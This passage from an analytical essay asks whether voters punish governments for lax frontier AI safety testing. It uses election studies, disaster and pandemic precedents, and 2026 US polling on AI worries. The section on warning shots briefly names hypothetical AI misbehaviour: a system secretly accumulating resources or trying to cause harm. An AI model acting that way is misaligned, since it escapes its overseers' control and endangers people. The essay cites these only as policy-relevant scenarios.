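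The main difficulty is that the vote may cause the opinion. Someone who supports Trump because of immigration may come to think that climate change is unimportant because Trump says so. McCrea, Leviston and Walker (2016), in *Climate Change Skepticism and Voting Behavior*, followed the same people over time after an election and found that voting influenced scepticism about climate change more than scepticism influenced voting intentions. They note that the pattern might differ before an election or mid-term. If the same pattern holds in America, Burgess's 3 points could be much too high, since adjusting for other opinions would not fully remove the influence of party.

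Heins, a hostile critic, objects in *The Conversation Leans on Flawed Polling Study* that Hillary Clinton's unpopularity distorts the comparison between 2016 and 2020. The Democratic share among voters who rated climate change important rose from 69% to 77%, and some of that increase may reflect a more popular candidate. The objection weakens the claim that the issue's influence was growing, but it matters less for the 2020 estimate. Burgess has since conceded, in Guided Civic Revival's *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election*, that nobody can estimate the size of the effect precisely, but still maintains that the issue clearly helped the Democrats.

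Even if the 3-point estimate is right, it includes everything voters associated with the two parties on climate change, so it is not a measure of audience costs. Trump had withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement in 2017, but he had also called climate change a hoax and rolled back 125 environmental rules and policies. The estimate cannot separate anger at the broken commitment from dislike of his other statements and policies.

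The evidence that climate change moves some votes is firmer. *Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) compared small areas within the same congressional district between 2000 and 2020, so the voters it compared had the same candidates. About eight extra days of extreme heat raised the Democratic margin by 0.9 points. The effects were larger in races where environmental issues were prominent, such as those for the Texas Railroad Commission. But voters were responding to weather they had felt, and people rarely feel the effects of a skipped safety test unless it leads to a disaster.

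The 2024 election shows that broad concern about an issue may count for little. About 65% of voters were concerned about the effects of climate change in their community, but Trump still won, and he withdrew the US from the Paris Agreement again on his first day back in office. In Floodlight's *Most in US worry about global warming*, Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication, described a "huge disconnect" between people's concerns and their votes. He said environmentally conscious voters have a poor record of turning out, and his survey found that 62% of people rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends.

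### How many voters are enough?

A voter who switches parties in a two-party race changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. So an issue decides the race if the net share of voters it moves to the party that would otherwise have lost is more than half the margin that party would have lost by.

That share depends on how many people would be willing to vote on the issue. If a third of them are not committed to either party, as in the electorate as a whole, and half of that third would otherwise have voted for the government, then one in six can switch. This would lower the government's lead by at most a third of the group's share of the electorate, so a group of 6% could lower it by up to 2 points.

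The next step is to multiply by the fraction who hear about the lapse and blame the government. The estimate also has to allow for people who care just as much but want the opposite. If they are a quarter of the group and equally likely to notice, the effect halves, because the government gains votes from that quarter while losing them from the other three quarters.

| Share of voters willing to vote on the issue | Fall in lead if all notice and blame the government | If a quarter do | If a quarter do, and a quarter of the group wants the opposite |
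|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 6% | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 12% | 4 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 36% | 12 points | 3 points | 1.5 points |

If a quarter of the group notice and nobody wants the opposite, the group would have to make up about 2.4% of voters to overturn a margin like Georgia's in 2020, about 7.2% to overturn one like Wisconsin's, and 36% to overturn a national lead of 3 points.

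How an issue's voters are split between the parties can matter more than how many of them there are. Gold (2024), in *Environmental Polling Consortium Quarterly Briefing*, reports that voters who named climate change as their top issue backed Harris by a wider margin than any other group. A Republican president has few votes left to lose among such voters. If only one in 50 of them could switch, instead of one in six, he would lose at most 0.24 points from a group of 6%, and 0.06 if a quarter noticed. Strong concern raises the share who can switch, because people who care enough about an issue may abandon a party they have always supported.

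Politicians have to act before they know what the margin will be. A president who expects to win by 10 points can ignore a group that makes up 6% of voters, while one who expects a margin of a point or less has a reason to keep that group happy, even if the election turns out not to be close.

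## Do voters punish lax preparation before a disaster, or only after one?

Voters rarely punish a government for neglecting a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. They sometimes do so after a disaster, although many governments gain support in the first weeks of a crisis. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the closest evidence comes from natural disasters, a nuclear accident, pandemics and the fear of nuclear war.

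### Relief wins votes and prevention does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They adjusted for national swings and disaster damage, and compared each county with itself over time so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

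Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 points in a county, and an estimated $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. The effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on it, about $6.7 million, reduced damage during the next election cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, a saving of about $7 per dollar. The figure rose to about $15 once they included savings in later years and allowed for interest and for defences wearing out. This is an average for the projects the government funded, and the next project might save less.

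They also tested why voters ignored prevention. One possibility was that voters credited the wrong president, but projects that began and ended within a single term won no votes either. Another was that voters overlooked small projects, but large ones did no better. The best-supported explanation was that people reward money paid directly to them. Relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, won no votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether they would have rewarded it. Safety tests for frontier AI are also a collective benefit, with no direct payment to individuals.

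These results concern rewards, but they also imply that a president who spent less on a county's flood defences lost no measurable support there. Healy and Malhotra also found no sign that damage hurt the president's party more in counties where the government had previously spent less on preparedness. But in some of those elections, the other party had held the presidency at the time of the earlier spending.

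Voters may have had good reasons for judging preparation only after a disaster. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) cautions that people's reactions to disasters don't necessarily show that they are irrational. Most people can't judge a levee before a flood, so the flood may be their first good evidence about the government that maintained it. They know even less about AI testing than about levees.

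Governments may be able to win votes by making prevention visible. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on disaster preparation. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

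### Fukushima and the vote in Baden-Württemberg

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Sixteen days later Baden-Württemberg, a German state with four of the country's 17 nuclear plants, held an election. The Christian Democrats (CDU), Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, had led the state since 1953. According to DW's *Green victory* (2011), the Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2%, enough to form a majority with the Social Democrats. The CDU fell by 5.2 points to 39%.

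Nuclear power dominated the end of the campaign. OSW's *Elections to regional parliaments* (2011) cites election-day survey estimates that 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former voters of its ally, the FDP, switched to the Greens. Stützle's *Balance of power* (2011) describes an election official who received requests from postal voters to change ballots they had already cast.

Merkel had tried to limit the damage. World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* reports that on 15 March she announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power and the immediate closure of the oldest plants. But her government had decided only the previous autumn to let the reactors run longer, so voters had a recent decision to hold against it, and the reversal may have looked like panic.

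No German reactor had failed, so this is a case of voters punishing a government for a danger that had not hurt them. But several things made that easier. AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011) notes that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had left deep scars in Germany, and voters could turn to the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades. The Greens also benefited from anger at an unpopular railway project in Stuttgart, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Germany's Greens rose from radical fringe to ruling power*, so Fukushima doesn't explain the whole swing. Australia has no nuclear power stations, and Crikey reported that Fukushima had no impact on the New South Wales election, held the day before the German vote.

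An AI accident abroad might hurt a lax government in the same way if an opposition party had already spent years arguing for strict rules. An election would probably also have to follow soon. An accident on a random date has about a 1% chance of falling in the last 16 days of a four-year term, and about a 12% chance of falling in the last six months.

### Covid and incumbent governments

Support for many governments rose in the first months of the Covid pandemic, even as it exposed how badly many countries had prepared. In Germany, the far-right opposition party AfD won fewer votes in counties with more early cases. In the United States, incumbents and their parties won 90% of the elections for governor and senator held during the pandemic, up from 81% in the preceding years. Nearly $1 trillion in federal aid to state and local governments may have helped the incumbents and their parties.

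The rise in the polls did not reliably improve election results. Armarium Interreta's *Pandemic Politics* (2021) found that governments facing an election during the pandemic did not do markedly better than they had in the previous election.

Incumbents lost some support because of pandemic deaths. In 2020 Donald Trump and other Republicans lost support where Covid had recently killed more people, after adjusting for how residents had voted in 2016. The effect was hard to see in the results, though, and Broadstreet concluded that the pandemic seemed to have had remarkably little direct effect on the election. *Do Pandemics Shape Elections?* examines the American elections of autumn 1918, held during a deadly influenza pandemic. Candidates of the governing party did slightly worse in counties with more flu deaths, but the swing was too small to decide the results, and the deaths had no effect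 on the presidential election two years later.

This evidence is a better guide to how voters judge a government's handling of a pandemic than to how they judge its preparation. People could see lockdowns and death counts, but few knew how many masks their government had stored beforehand. A government that had neglected AI safety might likewise gain support in the first weeks after a disaster if it seemed to be managing the emergency well.

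### The nuclear freeze

The nearest precedent for a popular campaign against a risk of extinction is the American movement for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In June 1982 nearly a million people joined a rally in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the country's voters. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. In five polls in 1983 an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

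The Democrats included the nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform. Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won about 59% of the vote and 49 of the 50 states. If 72% of voters still supported the freeze, at least 31% both supported it and voted for Reagan, which would be more than half of his voters. In 1982 people could vote on the freeze separately, but by 1984 it was one issue among many.

Wittner argues that the movement still changed policy. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that the White House had seen it as a threat "that could affect the election in '84". The administration sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In December Congress held up money for the new MX missile.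 *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) describes this as the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme.

Wittner also credits the movement with a part in the arms agreements of the following decade. That claim is harder to establish, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted deep cuts himself, though Wittner replies that Western disarmament campaigners had influenced him too. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* cites a fall in support for higher military spending, from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, but Reagan had raised that spending a great deal by then, and some people may have thought it was high enough. The evidence is strongest for the change in Reagan's language and the delay to the MX, since both came before Gorbachev took power.

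Reagan's response in 1982 suggests that a government may act because it fears losing votes, even if it would not have lost them. But the nuclear freeze campaigners had advantages that people worried about AI lack. Voters knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, and the freeze was a single, simple demand.

### How quickly attention fades

Wittner reports that media coverage of the freeze fell off rapidly after 1983. The economist Anthony Downs had described this pattern in a 1972 essay, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can solve it quickly. They gradually realise what they would have to give up to solve it, lose interest, and turn to a newer problem. Interest in the old one occasionally revives.

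Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it directly hurt only a minority, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was no longer exciting. The risk of an AI catastrophe meets the first two conditions, because no such catastrophe has hurt anyone so far and many people gain from fast AI development. New and surprising AI systems may keep the subject exciting for longer than most.

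Attention to a single event fades within weeks. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) finds that Twitter users' attention to a hurricane typically halves about every five days, which would leave less than 3% of it after four weeks. Attention to larger storms takes longer to die out, perhaps because people are still living with the damage. For aircraft crashes, *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) finds that the number of people killed made no significant difference to how fast readers lost interest in online articles about a crash.

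Even disaster victims can come to give protection a lower priority. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for most of it.

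Governments can keep working on a problem after the public loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In five policy areas, including welfare and transportation, this activity was on average 66% higher after its peak decade than before it. The growth of the federal government as a whole probably explains some of the increase. Even so, a few months of alarm about AI could lead to a testing agency that keeps working after the alarm fades.

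### Why punishment after a disaster may not deter laxity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that relaxing AI safety tests would raise a government's lead at the next election by 1 point, because companies would invest more. Voters would notice the change only if it led to a disaster. The government puts the chance of a disaster before the election at 1% and expects to lose 40 points if one happens. The expected loss is 0.4 points, so relaxing the tests still has an expected gain of 0.6 points.

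A bigger disaster doesn't change this calculation much, because the worst voters can do to a government is remove it. A leader who expects to lose office over an accident that kills a thousand people has nothing more to fear from voters over one that kills ten million. Leaders also have no electoral penalty to fear from a catastrophe so severe that nobody can hold an election, or from one they expect to happen after they have left office.

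A pledge to run the tests does not solve this problem if voters learn about the breach only from the disaster. Audience costs could then make a government more careful after a first catastrophe, but they could not prevent that catastrophe, and humanity might not recover from it. Leaders also have reasons to avoid a catastrophe that don't depend on a pledge or an election, such as the risk that they and their families would die in it.

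### Smaller incidents as warnings

A common reply is that smaller accidents, which AI researchers call warning shots, will probably come first and give voters and governments time to react. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible examples, including a small disaster, an AI system that slowly accumulates resources, and one that tries to cause harm and fails. It also suggests that researchers could stage controlled demonstrations.

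The Baden-Württemberg election supports this reply, since an accident in Japan was enough to move German votes. Some research on focusing events, the sudden disasters that draw attention to a wider problem, also supports it. The publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* says that public outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and politicians were already highly polarised over nuclear power. If an AI system tried to cause harm and failed, there would be even less to show on television.

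Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, found that only three of 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 led to a fundamental change in policy. Those three, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, caused the most economic damage, and each time an organised group or government agency was already pushing for the change. Before the 1868 flood, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had been warning that deforestation made flooding worse. The three floods did not stand out from the rest in deaths or media coverage. Swiss officials handled much of the policy themselves, so warnings may also influence policy through experts without changing many votes.

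Mass shootings in the United States have been repeated warnings about guns. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) studies 44 shootings between 2011 and 2021. After those that received the most coverage, people signed more petitions for gun control and donated more to groups that campaign for it, with no similar rise for gun rights. Shootings that received little coverage had little or no effect. But the paper also cites research showing that mass shootings do not change turnout or which party people vote for, and that state gun laws have tended to become less restrictive after them.

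A warning could even speed up an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hurts the winner and loser equally, so a higher estimate of the damage does not make either side more willing to slow down. If each side thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, a higher estimate gives it more reason to hurry. In the model, a warning helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards of the race, for example by making developers liable for damage.

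Angry voters could also reduce the rewards of racing, since a government that expected to lose office for it would gain less from winning. But voters can punish only their own government, and its rival might face no such pressure. The Fukushima disaster, for example, helped end the CDU's 58 years in power in Baden-Württemberg but apparently made no difference in New South Wales.

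## How worried are Americans about AI catastrophe, and how high does it rank among their concerns?

About three quarters of Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, and larger majorities want safety rules. But only 1% or 2% name AI when asked to choose a single issue, though about a third do when they can list as many important issues as they like. AI has become a higher priority since late 2025, and the polls suggest that data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, have contributed more to this than fear of catastrophe.

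### Fear of catastrophe

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

It is easy to answer yes to this question, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it. The Argument, an online magazine, asked a more demanding question in its poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Some of them had probably never considered the question and might give a different answer a month later.

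Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Testing systems for dangerous capabilities might help to prevent either kind of catastrophe. After an attack by humans, though, many voters would direct their anger at the attackers, which would make it easier for a government that had skipped the tests to escape blame.

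### Support for slowing down and for safety rules

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace. Earlier in the year, Fox News found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought AI was developing too quickly. When Quinnipiac offered people four options for what AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down.

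Support for rules is even higher. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who called it very important. Respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies by 86% to 9%, even if the standards slowed development. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

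*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast (76% to 54%), but the two groups gave human control similar importance.

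Respondents give up nothing by agreeing in polls like these, and they may not be agreeing to the same thing. "Guardrails" could mean age limits on chatbots or tests of whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon. Two of the questions did mention a downside for the country. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. People therefore still support caution when a question mentions some downside for the country. Neither question mentioned a personal sacrifice, such as a higher tax or a lost job.

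These figures help estimate the policy cost of lax conduct but not the inconsistency cost, because none of the questions mentioned a promise.

### Who paid for the polls

The organisations behind most of these figures have no obvious stake in the answers. The Associated Press and NORC fund the AP-NORC polls, according to the published results of a May poll (AP-NORC, 2026). Quinnipiac University runs its own poll and worked on the September one with its schools of computing and business. Pew Research Center (2026), whose polls on voters' priorities appear below, names The Pew Charitable Trusts as its main funder.

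Other pollsters have clients or causes. Blue Rose Research is the firm of David Shor, who advises Democrats, and its slide deck on AI includes tests of how much campaign videos raise support for the party. Navigator Research advises progressives on messaging. The Rainey Center is a policy group, and Narrative Strategies is a communications firm.

Their results on AI are still close to other pollsters'. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, which draws on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, 57% thought AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC poll found 64%, but 15% of Blue Rose's respondents were unsure, and the share among those who gave an opinion was 67%. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a Rainey Center poll in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear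 plan for AI regulation and job protection. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

A pollster's interests are easier to see in its choice and wording of questions. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives to innovate. It described the second option as allowing the companies to profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Given that wording, it is unsurprising that respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. Groups that campaign for strict AI rules, such as the AI Policy Institute, also publish polls, and readers should check their wording just as carefully.

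### Where AI ranks

Pollsters asked about the importance of AI in at least five different ways in 2026, and the answers ranged from 1% to 35%.

| What people could do | When | Who answered | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one issue from a long list | May | Likely voters in closely fought districts | 1% |
| Name their top two issues | May–June | Registered voters | 6% |
| Write in one issue | July | Adults | 2% |
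| Choose several issues from a list | September | Americans | 16% |
| Call any number of issues important | October | Adults | 35% |

The 1% comes from Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), which asked 1,500 people which issue Congress should make a top priority. The 6% is from The Argument's poll. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked which one issue people would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about, and 2% wrote something about technology or AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports the 16%, from a September Navigator survey in which 60% chose inflation and the cost of living. The 35% is from an AP-NORC poll of 8–12 October, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

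Most of the apparent surge in public interest in AI over the summer and autumn comes from the format of the poll questions. In the October poll, people could name AI among the most important issues for their vote without leaving out any other issue. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69%, the war with Iran 64% and AI 35%. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of the five.

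Questions that allow only one answer err in the opposite direction, because they don't count people's second choices. In Navigator's May survey, only 2% chose the conflict with Iran. The war may well have become more important to people by October, but it is hard to believe that the share who cared about it grew from 2% to 64%.

Pew's July survey shows how a list of answers changes people's responses. About half of the 3,554 participants were given an empty box, and the others chose from five issues or wrote in something else. Health care got 4% with the empty box and 19% with the list, the economy got 27% and 47%, and education got 1% and 5%. Many people could not think of an issue without help, since 27% of those with the empty box gave no answer or said they did not know, compared with 2% of those who saw the list. AI was not on the list, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to count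 it separately.

AI was on Navigator's list in May and 1% chose it, so it doesn't do badly only because pollsters leave it out. The comparison with Pew is rough, because Navigator polled voters in competitive districts and asked a different question. Still, AI's share seems to rise much more when people can give several answers than when AI is listed as an option.

Poll results also depend on how the answer options are labeled. In a Pew poll, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In a Gallup poll the same month, 50% of registered voters called it extremely important (Khatib 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*).

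Ratings may also overstate how many votes a government stands to lose. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats in Gallup's October survey rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If the same was true of the AP-NORC poll, the 35% includes many people who were going to vote against a Republican government anyway.

A vote is more like the one-answer questions than the ratings, because each person has to fit every issue into a single choice. Someone who calls AI and six other issues important will probably vote on one of the other six. But a voter who thinks the parties are equally good on living costs may decide on her second or third issue, which the one-answer questions don't measure. The share of Americans willing to vote on AI is therefore probably well below 35% and somewhat above 2%. The 6% who put AI in their top two seems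 a reasonable guess for mid-2026, and the share may have been higher by the autumn. By the earlier estimate, a 6% share could cut a government's lead by at most 2 points.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April. It found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters in the midterm elections, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answer. These expectations matter nearly as much as voters' own views, because leaders are restrained only by punishment they foresee.

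### How AI can beat guns and abortion and still rank low

Blue Rose's findings look contradictory. In January it ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. In April its polling showed AI was a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

Both can be true, because ten issues ranked below AI in January, and guns, climate change and abortion may have been among them. If they weren't, AI could still have overtaken them by April, since its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

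Pollsters sometimes build a long ranking by showing each person two issues at a time and asking which is more important. This method can favour an issue that many people care about a little. The table shows how 100 invented voters rank five issues.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Living costs | Health care | AI | Guns | Abortion |
| 10 | Guns | Living costs | Health care | AI | Abortion |
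| 10 | Abortion | Living costs | Health care | AI | Guns |

Suppose nobody has AI among their top two issues. AI would then score 0% in The Argument's poll, while guns and abortion would score 10% each. But if a pollster asked these people to choose between AI and guns, AI would win by 90 to 10, because the voters who put abortion first also care more about AI than about guns. AI would beat abortion by the same margin. If Blue Rose compared issues in pairs, its April result could occur even if AI had hardly any committed voters.

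A politician facing these 100 people should worry more about the ten who rank guns first than about the 80 who rank AI third. Ranking higher than guns does not give AI as an issue the influence that gun owners have had over senators.

### What people mean by "AI"

People who name AI as a priority may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or catastrophe. Polls that ask about these worries separately find at least as much concern about privacy and jobs as about catastrophe. In an April poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The split was 56% to 21% on job creation and 42% to 27% on the national economy. On people's daily lives, the negative view led by only 5 points. A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May found that most people, both younger and older, expected AI to reduce the number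 of jobs.

People worry more about AI's effect on workers in general than on their own or their relatives' jobs. In Blue Rose's surveys, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it in the next year.

That 56% is odd, because only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second figure should be at least as large as the first. Mentioning AI apparently makes people report more worry, and mentioning human survival in a poll may do the same.

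Electricity use has become a large part of public concern about AI. In Navigator's September survey, 44% chose energy use and higher utility bills as a concern about data centres, and 38% chose their use of scarce water. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their vote. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects has grown over the past year.

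Some concern about AI may not be counted under "AI" in the rankings. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system that favours the rich. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill may tell a pollster that their main issue is the cost of living. The rankings would then understate how many votes AI affects, but this kind of anger would not make a government keep a promise to test frontier systems.

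Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who uses AI to prepare assignments, told Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press that the government had to protect children, teenagers and privacy. She was also frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulation. A politician could address her concern about children without having frontier systems tested for dangerous capabilities.

Most voters who put AI among their top two concerns probably did so for some reason other than fear of extinction. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or about a third of the 6% who ranked it that high. This is only a little higher than the 27% among all voters, though rounding makes the comparison imprecise.

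By this measure, at most about 2% of American voters in June ranked AI near the top of their concerns because they expected it to end humanity, and some of them were surely thinking about jobs as well. By the earlier estimate, a group that size could lower a government's lead by at most 0.7 points. The Argument's question leaves out people who fear a lesser catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions, so the number of people who might vote on frontier safety is probably larger.

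### What changed during 2026

The best evidence of change comes from Navigator, which asked several of the same questions in December 2025 and September 2026.

| Share of Americans | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name AI as a policy priority | 7% | 16% |
| View AI unfavourably | 41% | 51% |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 32% | 58% |
| Strongly oppose one | 17% | 36% |
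| Think data centres are bad for the country | 18% | 41% |

Opposition to data centres grew far more than dislike of AI. Part of the increase must come from people who had no opinion in December and formed one when a company announced a project nearby or a politician started talking about bills. Navigator's report doesn't include respondents' reasons for naming AI as a priority, so we can't be sure that data centres caused the rise from 7% to 16%. But they are the only worry in these polls that clearly grew over the same months.

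Other measures hardly moved. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. The share who think AI is moving too fast was about 60% in the Fox News poll early in the year and 64% in the AP-NORC poll in September. Those polls sampled different groups, and the second had a margin of error of almost 3 points, so there may have been no increase.

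September was a good month to look for the effect of warnings about AI. Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and Ortutay and Sanders write that even leaders of frontier AI companies had called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC were both polling at the end of that month. If the warnings had raised general alarm about AI by 10 points, the polls' questions on harm and pace would probably have shown it.

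These polls could have missed a more specific effect. Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives, and people can become more afraid of a rogue AI next decade without expecting their own lives to get worse now. The 73% who were concerned about human survival would be the right figure to track, but it needs an earlier figure from the same pollster for comparison. Navigator asked its questions nine months apart, so its results can't show whether AI became a priority gradually or jumped after a particular event. Blue Rose's January finding does show that the rise began before any of the events of 2026.

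Polls differ on which age group is more worried about AI. Early in the year, a Fox News poll found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. In September, the AP-NORC poll found that adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. Opinion may have shifted, or the results may differ because Fox News surveyed registered voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults. If young people are becoming the most worried group, the electoral effect will be smaller than the polls suggest, because they are less likely to vote.

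### Why a quarter of voters fear extinction and rank other things higher

The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which is too strong. Respondents could name only two issues, so the group includes anyone who would have ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and health care.

In a June survey of 1,033 registered voters, Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48% had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs and access. Yet in Navigator's September survey, 38% named health care as a priority, more than twice the share that named AI. Heavy news coverage is evidently not enough to make an issue a priority for voters.

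Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for The Argument, think the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. The poll gives this view some support. Most voters opposed banning automation, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI.

Some people also see no point in worrying about something they cannot affect. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

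Party politics gives voters little reason to prioritize AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked people which party they agreed with on each of 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither, far more than on any other subject. People who think both parties are equally bad on AI have no reason to base their vote on it, so they may reasonably focus on other issues.

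Finally, some respondents may not believe what they told the pollster. Someone who truly expected AI to cause human extinction would presumably have trouble ranking any other concern above it. Calling extinction likely takes only one click, and the answer may express a general dislike of AI companies or of the country's direction.

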